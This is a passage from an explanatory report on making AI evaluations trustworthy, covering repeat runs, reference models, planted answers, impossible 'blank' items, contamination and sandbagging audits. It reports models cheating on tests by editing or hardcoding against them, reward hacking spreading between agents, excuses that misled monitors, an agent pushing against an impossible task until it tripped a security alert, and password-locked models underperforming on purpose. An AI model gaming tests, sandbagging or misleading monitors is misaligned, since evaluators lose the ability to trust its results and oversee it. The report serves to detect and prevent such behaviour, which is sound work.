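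n = 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the 1.5 points that was typical for Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each model and a 1-point difference takes 36. This can be expensive, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from Rabanser's group, argues that repeat runs should be a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

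### Results that repeat but are wrong

Low noise is not evidence that a score is honest. In the 200-item example, there are 60 items the model never passes. Suppose the answers to 30 of them leak and the model now passes those every time. Its score rises from 60% to 75%, but the standard error on repeat runs is still 1.6 points. If the answers to the 40 uncertain items leak instead, the score rises to 70% and the standard error falls to zero, so contamination makes the test look more precise. Something similar happened at Busang, where the results from Bre-X's salted duplicates began to agree when the company switched to 750 g portions.

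A model that always fails 40 items it could pass would score 40%, again with a standard error of 1.6 points. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office software tasks, the model Doubao scored 0.10 out of 1 on the same expense claim three times in a row. It probably couldn't do the task, but a model that sandbagged consistently would have produced the same three scores. Graders can also be consistently wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a grader's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

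Repeat runs can expose a model that cheats or sandbags only some of the time. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file. These included the seven highest-scoring runs, the best of which scored more than five standard deviations above the best run that followed the rules. But if each run has a 10 in 312 chance of breaking the rules, the chance of seeing at least one violation is only about 15% with five runs, compared with 82% with 52. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka identified the violations by inspecting the code, because a high score alone could have come from a better program.

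## Running models and answers with known results

To find an error that repeats in every run, an evaluator has to put something with a known result through the same process. This can be a model whose score other evaluators have agreed on, which tests the whole process, or a set of answers that people have already judged right or wrong, which tests only the grader.

### Where the agreed value comes from

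Laboratories agree on the value of a reference sample in what Simón Méndez calls a round-robin test. Simón Méndez advises against using a reference sample to check the laboratory that prepared it, if there is a choice.

The AI equivalent would be one fixed version of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Several evaluators would run it on the same items and agree on a score. They can compare hashes to check that they have the same file. But the score also depends on the prompts, settings and grader, so it applies only to that model under one written procedure. If the evaluators replace the grader, they need to agree on a new score.

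Suppose five evaluators each run the model ten times on 200 items, and their average scores are 59.0%, 60.5%, 60.0%, 61.0% and 52.5%. The mean is 58.6% and the median is 60.0%. The median is safer because one bad result hardly moves it. The evaluators should still find out why the fifth average is lower, since the other four could all have made the same mistake.

Published scores are a poor source of agreed values. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

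In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe what is probably the closest existing practice. They maintain inspect_evals, a collection of more than 70 evaluations that volunteers have rewritten to run on common software. Before accepting a new one, they run frontier models on part of it and check that the scores are within 5% of the reference results. Larger deviations are fairly common, because the original authors often omit details such as the temperature.

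To save money, contributors often run a random subset, spending at most $100 or using 10% to 20% of the items. This makes the check very noisy. If the 5% means percentage points, a correct copy of a 200-item test would fail about half the time when a model scoring around 60% runs on only 40 of the items. Comparing results item by item would remove most of this noise, but that requires published original results for each item. The check is also not blind, and it tests the code when someone adds or changes an evaluation, not each time an evaluator uses it.

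### Choosing three reference models

For a mine, Simón Méndez recommends at least three reference samples: one near the cutoff (the lowest grade worth mining), one near the deposit's average, and one near its 95th percentile. In an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to the cutoff is the score at which somebody has to act. For example, if a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more on a test of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator could choose reference models with agreed scores of 20%, 60% and 90%.

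Running three models can reveal faults that running one would not. The table shows the expected scores if the grader wrongly fails a tenth of the correct answers, wrongly passes a tenth of the incorrect ones, or does both.

| Fault | 20% model | 60% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 10% of correct answers | 18% | 54% | 81% |
| Passes 10% of incorrect answers | 28% | 64% | 91% |
| Both | 26% | 58% | 82% |

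When the grader makes both errors, they nearly cancel out for the middle model, and an evaluator who used only that model would probably miss them. The low model is best for detecting a lenient grader because it has many wrong answers that could pass. The high model is best for detecting a strict grader or a broken tool.

On the hardest tests, there may be no open-weight model that scores near 90%. The evaluator could instead submit correct solutions written in advance, as if a model had produced them. These should score 100%, but they test only the grading and perhaps the tools, not the connection to a model or the model's settings.

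A blind check with reference models could work as follows. The steps are adapted from mining, and no evaluator is known to have carried out all of them.

1. Someone outside the evaluation team chooses the three models and records their hashes and agreed scores.
2. This person runs each model about 20 times through the finished evaluation to find its usual average and standard deviation.
3. The evaluator receives the three reference models and the model under test through the same interface, labelled A to D in random order.
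4. The evaluator runs and grades all four in the same way, and hands over the scores before learning which model is which.
5. The person with the key compares the reference scores with their expected ranges before anyone publishes the fourth score.

### Reading a control chart

A control chart plots the results for one reference model in order of date. It has a central line at the evaluator's own usual average and limits three standard deviations on either side. For the 200-item test in the previous section, the standard deviation between runs was 1.6 points. If the middle model usually averages 60.0%, the limits are

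60.0 ± 3 × 1.6 = 55.2% and 64.8%.

Suppose the model answers 115 of the 200 items correctly in March (57.5%). That is about 1.6 standard deviations below average, so the run passes. In April it answers 108 correctly (54.0%), which is 3.75 standard deviations below average, so the run fails. Chance alone would put only about one run in 370 outside the limits, so the evaluator should look for a fault before trusting the other April scores.

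Results inside the limits are consistent but not necessarily accurate. If the agreed value were 63% and the evaluator's 20 runs averaged 60%, the chart would look normal even though the scores were about 3 points too low on average. The standard error of that average is 1.6/√20 ≈ 0.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Simón Méndez therefore recommends first setting aside the readings outside the limits, then comparing the average of the rest with the agreed value.

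Averaging more runs lets the check detect smaller faults. With limits at three standard errors, the check has an 80% chance of detecting a fault that shifts the score by about 3.84 × 1.6/√n points, where n is the number of runs averaged.

| Runs averaged | Smallest shift detected 80% of the time | Equivalent share of correct answers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 10% |
| 4 | 3.1 points | 5% |
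| 10 | 1.9 points | 3% |
| 25 | 1.2 points | 2% |

A chart can also reveal small faults that persist. A loss of 2 points would push a single run outside the limits only about 4% of the time, but most later runs would fall below the central line. Eight runs in a row would fall on the same side by chance only once in 128 times.

Some real faults are much larger. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the same fault had left a random 22% of answers blank for a reference model that averages 60%, the model would have scored about 47%, which is eight standard deviations lower.

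A low token budget does not affect all models equally. A reference model that writes short answers might finish within the budget and score its usual 60%, while a new model that reasons at length runs out of tokens. An evaluator should therefore choose reference models that use the same tools as the model under test and write answers of about the same length. Mining companies similarly try to match reference samples to the composition of their rock. Matching gets harder as a frozen model ages, so the evaluator has to replace the reference models from time to time and agree on new reference values.

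Even a well-matched reference model tests only the evaluation process. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares tests of forensic examiners to the calibration of an instrument, where passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing invalidates any claim to accuracy. Suppose the three reference models score 20%, 60% and 90% as expected, and the new model scores 35%. The evaluator then has good reason to think the prompts, tools and grader were working. But the new model may have sandbagged, meaning it gave wrong answers on purpose, and the reference models would have scored the same either way. Testing for that requires a reference model that somebody has trained to sandbag.

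### Planting answers to test the grader

Reference models can reveal that something is wrong without showing whether the grader is at fault. To test the grader separately, an evaluator can mix answers that experts have already judged into the batch of real ones. Two error rates matter:

false pass rate = wrong answers that the grader passes ÷ all planted wrong answers

false fail rate = correct answers that the grader fails ÷ all planted correct answers

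Suppose the evaluator plants 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, and the grader passes 8 of the wrong ones and fails 5 of the correct ones. The rates are 8% and 5%. A model that really answers 30% of items correctly should then receive a score of

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 34.1%.

The evaluator can also work backwards from the reported score:

true score = (reported score − false pass rate) ÷ (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate) = (0.341 − 0.08) ÷ 0.87 = 30%.

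With these error rates, a model with a true score of 80% would get 77.6%, so the grader makes the gap between the two models look smaller than it is. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. If the 8% comes from grading 100 wrong answers, its margin of error is about 5 points either way. Even if the grader passed none of the 100, its actual false pass rate could be as high as 3%.

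The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automated graders with human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human marks to correct an average based on many automatic ones. A representative sample contains the same kinds of answers as the real test. But if a model gets only 5% of the items right, a sample of 100 will contain about five correct answers, too few to estimate the false fail rate. A grader that failed everything would still agree with the human markers 95% of the time. Planting equal numbers of correct and wrong answers avoids this problem.

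The planted answers also have to be hard enough to grade. If several experts must agree on every answer, the evaluator will tend to discard the borderline ones, and the grader will look more accurate than it is on real answers. Changing a single fact in a correct answer is one way to make a wrong answer that is difficult to spot.

Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tried this approach in a small chemistry pilot. Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT the results of a student experiment that makes adipic acid, and asked it to calculate the yield and evaluate the work. One version of the results was correct, and five each contained a planted error. ChatGPT found three of the five errors at first. It found the other two after Lavinda wrote that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong, without saying what.

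One of the errors ChatGPT had missed was a volume of 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. It accepted the larger volume, decided that another ingredient must have run out first, and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. After noticing the wrong unit, it kept the 51.2%, although the correct figure was about 55.5%. A grader can therefore find an error and still get the consequences wrong, so an evaluator should check its reasons as well as its marks. ChatGPT got every calculation right on the correct version, but when asked to look for problems, it called the melting point "almost too good". This unfounded suspicion would have gone unnoticed without a correct version.

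The pilot is useful mainly for its design. It had six conversations and 18 responses, with one run per case and only one chemistry experiment. ChatGPT's free version did not show which model was answering. Lavinda coded all the responses alone, knowing which case was which, and three of the five cases changed more than the intended fact. Even if the five errors had been a random sample, finding three of them would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

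### Graders that prefer their own model's work

Language-model graders may also favour answers written by the same model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

A model's preference for its own work is not always a bias, because the work may be better. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which the preference remained after researchers accounted for quality. It also mentions a more innocent explanation, that the same standard of good style may shape both a model's writing and its grading. The cause makes little difference to an evaluator, since a model that shares the grader's style gets a higher score either way.

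Other experiments found little or no such bias. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models scoring stories favoured their own model family only slightly. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents did not grade code higher when told it came from their own company. Claude rated code about equally whether it was labelled as coming from Claude or its competitor Codex, and preferred code labelled as human. These results do not rule out a bias in other settings, since the coding experiment tested the effect of a label, not of a familiar style, and judging stories is partly a matter of taste. The size of the bias probably depends on the task and the grader, so evaluators should measure it for the grader they use.

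Planted answers are well suited to testing whether a grader favors its own model family, because experts have already decided which answers are wrong. The evaluator can plant wrong answers from the grader's family and from other models, then compare the false pass rates. If the grader passes 14 of 100 wrong answers from its own family and 6 of 100 from others, the difference is 8 points with a standard error of about 4.2, which is suggestive but could still be chance. With 200 answers of each kind and the same rates, the standard error would be about 3 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The wrong answers in the two groups should be about equally hard to spot, or the comparison will reflect that difference in difficulty instead of the grader's bias.

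### Keeping the checks blind

Commercial reference samples usually come as packets of powder, and Geology for Investors' *QA/QC of Geochemical Data* calls their appearance "a dead giveaway" to laboratories. A laboratory that sees the same material often enough can also learn what result to report. The article suggests companies make their own reference samples that look like the rest of the batch. This costs more, because several laboratories should measure the new material before the company uses it.

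A laboratory that recognises a test can do well on it without cheating. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that some laboratories measure a declared test sample several times and report the average, although they measure real samples only once. Averaging four measurements halves the random error a client would normally get. Anecdotally, some laboratories also stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments before a test. An AI evaluator who recognised a reference model might re-run items that had crashed, or look for a bug only because the score was not the expected 60%. A new model has no expected score, so nobody would take the same trouble over it.

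In a 1977 national study, forensic laboratories made more false positive and more false negative errors on blind samples than on declared ones, according to Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. They also cite a later analysis which suggests that blind testing can reduce error rates by as much as 46%, depending on how biased the people tested are and what penalties they face. The usual reduction may be much smaller.

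Hundl and colleagues' laboratory, the Houston Forensic Science Center, carefully disguises its blind samples. For a drink-driving case, its quality team buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the seller's label and puts the tubes in an ordinary police kit. The team invents a suspect with a name, address and driving licence number, and gets a case number from the police system. From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 blind samples of various kinds, and analysts recognised only 51 of them, about 5%. Some analysts may have had suspicions they did not report, but the figure suggests that blind testing is practical when a separate team prepares the samples and the police cooperate.

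Removing a reference model's name is easy if a separate team passes on the requests and answers, but its speed, price or familiar writing style could still identify it. Graders may also recognise the style. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, GPT-4 was significantly better at recognising its own text than two weaker models were at recognising theirs. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that declared forensic tests differ from real cases in their packaging and paperwork. Planted transcripts could similarly stand out if they had a different format or were unusually short.

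An evaluator could follow the mining companies' example and make a reference model in-house, by training an open-weight model further so that it writes differently. The new model would need its own agreed value, because the training could also change its score. Rotating several existing models would be cheaper, although staff might gradually learn to recognise those too.

The person with the key can test the blinding by asking the evaluator, after each evaluation, to guess which of the four models was new. Random guesses would be right about 5 times in 20 evaluations. The chance of getting at least 10 right by random guessing is only 1.4%, so an evaluator who did that well could probably tell the models apart, and the reference models would need to be changed.

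## Using unsolvable and unseen items to catch cheating and contamination

Reference models and planted answers can show that the tools and the grader work, but not whether the model under test got its score by solving the tasks as intended. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. It was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

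A blank sample, such as barren rock, makes cheating easier to recognise. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is an item that no model can pass honestly. If a model passes one, it cheated or had seen the expected answer, unless the item is faulty.

### Where to put a blank

Mining companies put a blank straight after a rich sample because carry-over is most likely there. AI agents can similarly carry cheating from one item to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents that first saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

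If several items share a conversation, a blank should go right after an item on which the model could have cheated and been marked correct. If every item starts in a new conversation and a clean environment, the order should matter little. The evaluator should then put blanks among the items where cheating is easiest and give them the same tools, feedback and access to the tests. Blanks meant to detect contamination probably work best among the oldest and most widely copied public items. No evaluator is known to have compared these placements.

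### Three kinds of item

| Item | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a contradictory test | The instructions call for 4 and the test demands 5 | The model passes |
| Question with a wrong answer key | The correct answer is C and the key says B | The model answers B more often than honest mistakes would explain |
| New item matched to an old public one | A fresh problem of the same type and difficulty | The model does much worse on new items than on old ones |

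A wrong answer key can reveal that a model has found the key during the test. The false answers appear nowhere else, so the model can't have learned them from public training data. On multiple-choice questions, however, a model can also pick the false answer by mistake. Suppose a model answers 80% of such questions correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options. It will match the wrong key on about 6.7% of questions, or 4 out of 60. Mistakes alone would produce ten or more matches less than 1% of the time.

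An honest model can pass new items, so they are not strictly blanks either. The difference between its scores on old and new items should be zero, provided the two sets are equally hard.

### Cheating rates on impossible tasks

The best-developed blanks in AI are coding tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts them from two public benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. A language model altered the tests that check the code. In the one-off version, it changed one expected result so that, for example, a function that should return 4 has to return 5 to pass. This is the closest tested equivalent of a wrong answer key. In the conflicting version, it kept the true test and added the false one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5. Each version has 103 LiveCodeBench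 tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer. One GPT-5 solution created a value that counted as equal to any text, so two incompatible tests both passed.

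Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with looser wording and 1% with the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and ask for human help lowered the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

Cheating remains common in some newer models. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the instructions, and gave them to seven models.

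| Tasks | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% |
| | o3 | 49% |
| LiveCodeBench tasks, both versions (Ghosh) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% |
| 20 Python tasks (Ozer and Nti) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| | Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
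| | Kimi K3 | 69% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on more than a fifth of Ghosh's tasks and on none of Ozer and Nti's. The tasks and instructions differed, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. To measure how much cheating affects a particular test, an evaluator needs unsolvable items made from that test and given with the same instructions.

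Evaluators can also check that blanks work by trying them on a model trained to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

### Cheating on real items

Evaluators usually have to search the transcripts to find cheating on real items. Hamin and Edelman defined cheating in 2025 for CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models. Under their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". The model need not intend to deceive. In one form of cheating, solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, for instance online or in a leftover file. In another,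 grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating with a language-model tool, and people confirmed the cases where cheating had succeeded. Agents solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in at least 0.1% to 0.2% for each type of cheating on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench tasks. On CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, the figure was 4.8%. Several models used the same loopholes in the same few tasks. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Agents often tried to guess the answers to Cybench puzzles but never guessed right.

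*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AISI, similarly reports that every model the institute checked sometimes attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, so it became an unplanned blank. The model attempting it tried so persistently to get around the problem that it triggered a security alert. It did no damage, but evaluators who plant impossible tasks should isolate them well.

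Transcript searches miss some cheating, and blanks can help measure how much. Any pass on a sound blank is a known case of cheating, so the evaluator can count how many of these cases the search finds. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Some excuses misled the monitors, such as a claim that the code had to remain compatible with an older version.

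### How many blanks it takes to catch cheating

Suppose a model cheats successfully on a share p of blanks, independently each time. The chance that it passes at least one of n blanks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 10%, 29 blanks give a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%. If p is 1%, it takes 299 blanks to reach the same chance.

| Share of blanks passed by cheating | Blanks needed for a 95% chance of at least one pass | Chance of at least one pass with 30 blanks |
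|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 29 | 96% |
| 5% | 59 | 79% |
| 2% | 149 | 45% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% |

Blanks are better at finding frequent cheating than rare cheating. At the 0.3% rate that CAISI found on Cybench, an evaluator would need almost 1,000 blanks to be confident of catching any, and Cybench has only 40 tasks. How much cheating a clean result rules out also depends on the number of blanks. A model that passes none of 29 blanks could still be cheating nearly 10% of the time.

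The calculation applies to real items only if the model cheats on blanks as often as on real items. If a model cheats on 10% of real items but only 5% of blanks, 29 blanks catch it 77% of the time instead of 95%. Small details can change how often a model cheats. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a sentence told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classed 82.5% of the results on one kind of task as cheating, but only 16.3% on a task whose data contained no real pattern. That task is the most like a blank, and an evaluator who relied on it alone would have badly underestimated cheating on the others.

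Blanks can also exaggerate how much cheating raises a score, because a model can't pass them honestly. Suppose a model solves 80% of real items honestly and cheats on a fifth of the rest. It scores 84%, of which 4 points come from cheating, but it passes 20% of the blanks. Subtracting the pass rate on blanks from the score would therefore overcorrect for cheating.

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, possibly because an agent has to understand the code before it can find a shortcut. Blanks based only on the hardest items could therefore miss some cheating.

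The formula also assumes that the blanks are independent, which is doubtful if they all depend on the same trick. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of Ghosh's 90 one-off tasks but none of the 90 conflicting ones, because changing the code for a single input can't satisfy two opposite tests. An evaluator with only the conflicting tasks would have concluded that the model rarely or never cheats, so it is safer to use several kinds of blank.

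A model that recognises a blank may behave differently. Only 1 of Ghosh's 570 transcripts without a warning about monitoring contained a remark that the task looked like a test. This is mildly reassuring, but the records did not include the models' private reasoning.

### False alarms

A faulty blank can make an honest model look as if it cheated. Zhong and colleagues checked each altered SWE-bench task by running its tests on the known correct solution and on the unchanged code, both of which should fail. At least one passed in 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, so the researchers removed those tasks as faulty. They could not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those had no standard solutions.

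Even a blank that passes this check may have an honest solution that nobody considered. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had written more general code to handle unexpected tests. It would be unfair to call such a pass cheating without reading the transcript.

Unclear instructions can also cause false alarms. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, without saying which mattered more. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority and telling agents to report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only nine of its problems were ambiguous.

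Confusion does not explain every case. In 97% of Ozer and Nti's cheating cases, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, and in 34% it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Still, a developer could fairly dispute the result if the instructions did not specify which should take priority. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating all the rules the evaluator intends to enforce, and only those. The instructions for the real items should state the same rules, or the blanks will measure behaviour under clearer instructions than the rest of the test.

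### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Contamination from training is harder to find in a transcript, because a model that remembers an answer may simply write it down. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it had helped select from SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, and many of the tests were flawed.

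To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. Each model could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks. Gemini could do this for one task when given only its identifier. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks is convincing, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

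The flawed tests worked as accidental blanks. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail unless the model happened to choose that name. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's later release notes in its reasoning, and the hidden tests required that parameter. Contamination may not explain all 31, since a model can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code.

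OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation because a similar audit suggested that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, so at least some of the passes must have been on broken tasks. This doesn't prove contamination either, because some of the broken tasks had tests that were too easy to pass.

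### Comparing old and new items

A model may score lower on a new benchmark because it hasn't seen the items before, or because they are harder or faulty. To tell which, the evaluator needs new items of the same type, length and difficulty as the old ones, and a reference model that can't have seen either set. An older open-weight model would work if its training ended before anyone published the old items.

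Suppose the model under test scores 78% on 200 old items and 66% on 200 new ones. The drop is 12 points, with a standard error of about 4.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the reference model also drops, from 55% to 50%, which suggests the new items are about 5 points harder. That leaves 7 points that contamination might explain. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of those 7 points is about 6.7, so the evidence is weak. With 2,000 items in each set and the same scores, the standard error would be about 2.1 points and the evidence much stronger.

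The correction is still approximate, because items that are 5 points harder for a weak model may be 2 or 10 points harder for a strong one. Several reference models of different abilities would help. The new items also no longer count as new once they have been sent to a developer's servers, so the evaluator has to record which developers have received them.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data their developers never see. According to NIST (2026), organisations can contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, or submit a model for testing. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, in which a model receives images and text and answers in text.

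| Domain | What the model has to do | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | A basic task in controlling the devices | 641 |
| Human genome | Help to check genetic variants | 10,000 |
| Public safety | Recognise emergencies in images | 3,000 |

The programme started with results from only one example model, and the evaluation period began in August. NIST plans to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks. It warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on the current few tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

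Keeping the data secret should prevent most contamination from training, but NIST would need matched public items to measure how contaminated a model's scores on public benchmarks are. Secrecy also doesn't rule out grader gaming during the test, so blanks could still be useful. Participation is voluntary, and none of the first three tests measures a dangerous capability.

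## Testing for deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags can pass all the checks described so far. Suppose a new model could answer 70% of the items on a test of dangerous capabilities but always gets half of those wrong on purpose, so it scores 35%. The reference models still get their usual scores, and repeat runs agree closely. The model passes no blanks, since it isn't trying to score higher than it should. A second evaluator who runs the same test also measures 35%.

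Honest laboratories also agreed on the salted samples from Busang, but Freeport could drill new samples from rock that nobody had tampered with. An AI evaluator can't get clean samples by writing new test items, because the model itself gives the wrong answers and will do so again. The evaluator therefore has to find signs of sandbagging in the answers or inside the model, train the model until it stops, or keep it from recognising the test.

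There is little evidence that models sandbag without being told to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by UK AISI, says that models sometimes sandbagged when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of spontaneous attempts. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites 2024 experiments in which some frontier models strategically underperformed on their own, though in scenarios researchers had constructed. A developer could also train a model to sandbag, which would be closer to what the salters did.

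### The auditing game

Researchers at UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used a game between two teams of three or four people to test whether evaluators could detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The blue team received the models' weights and had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The tasks covered reasoning, coding, hacking puzzles, difficult science questions and noughts and crosses. The blue team could compare each model with a small reference model that it knew to be honest.

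The sandbagging models were password-locked, meaning they underperformed unless the prompt contained a particular string. With the password, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task. An honest model could score no more than 5 points below the model the red team had made it from. These rules established which models were sandbagging. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to the honest models, and give understandable evidence for each accusation.

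The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase and could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train them. Nobody told the team the results between the phases.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
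| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The team's percentages may overstate its confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme answers. Five models are too few to measure skill, since someone flipping a coin for each would get one or none right 19% of the time.

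### What the blue team tried

Reading the transcripts revealed nothing suspicious about Cedar and produced many false alarms about other models. An AI tool that the team used to compare transcripts flagged Baobab partly because its score on the science questions, 49.9%, was so close to 50%. The team also thought Yew was almost certainly sandbagging, although Yew was in effect a copy of the reference model, which they knew to be honest. They had expected the models under test to be more capable than the reference and became suspicious when Yew wasn't.

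The team also tried a range of prompts, expecting them to help sandbagging models more than honest ones. But some honest models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes in response to irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Different honest models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

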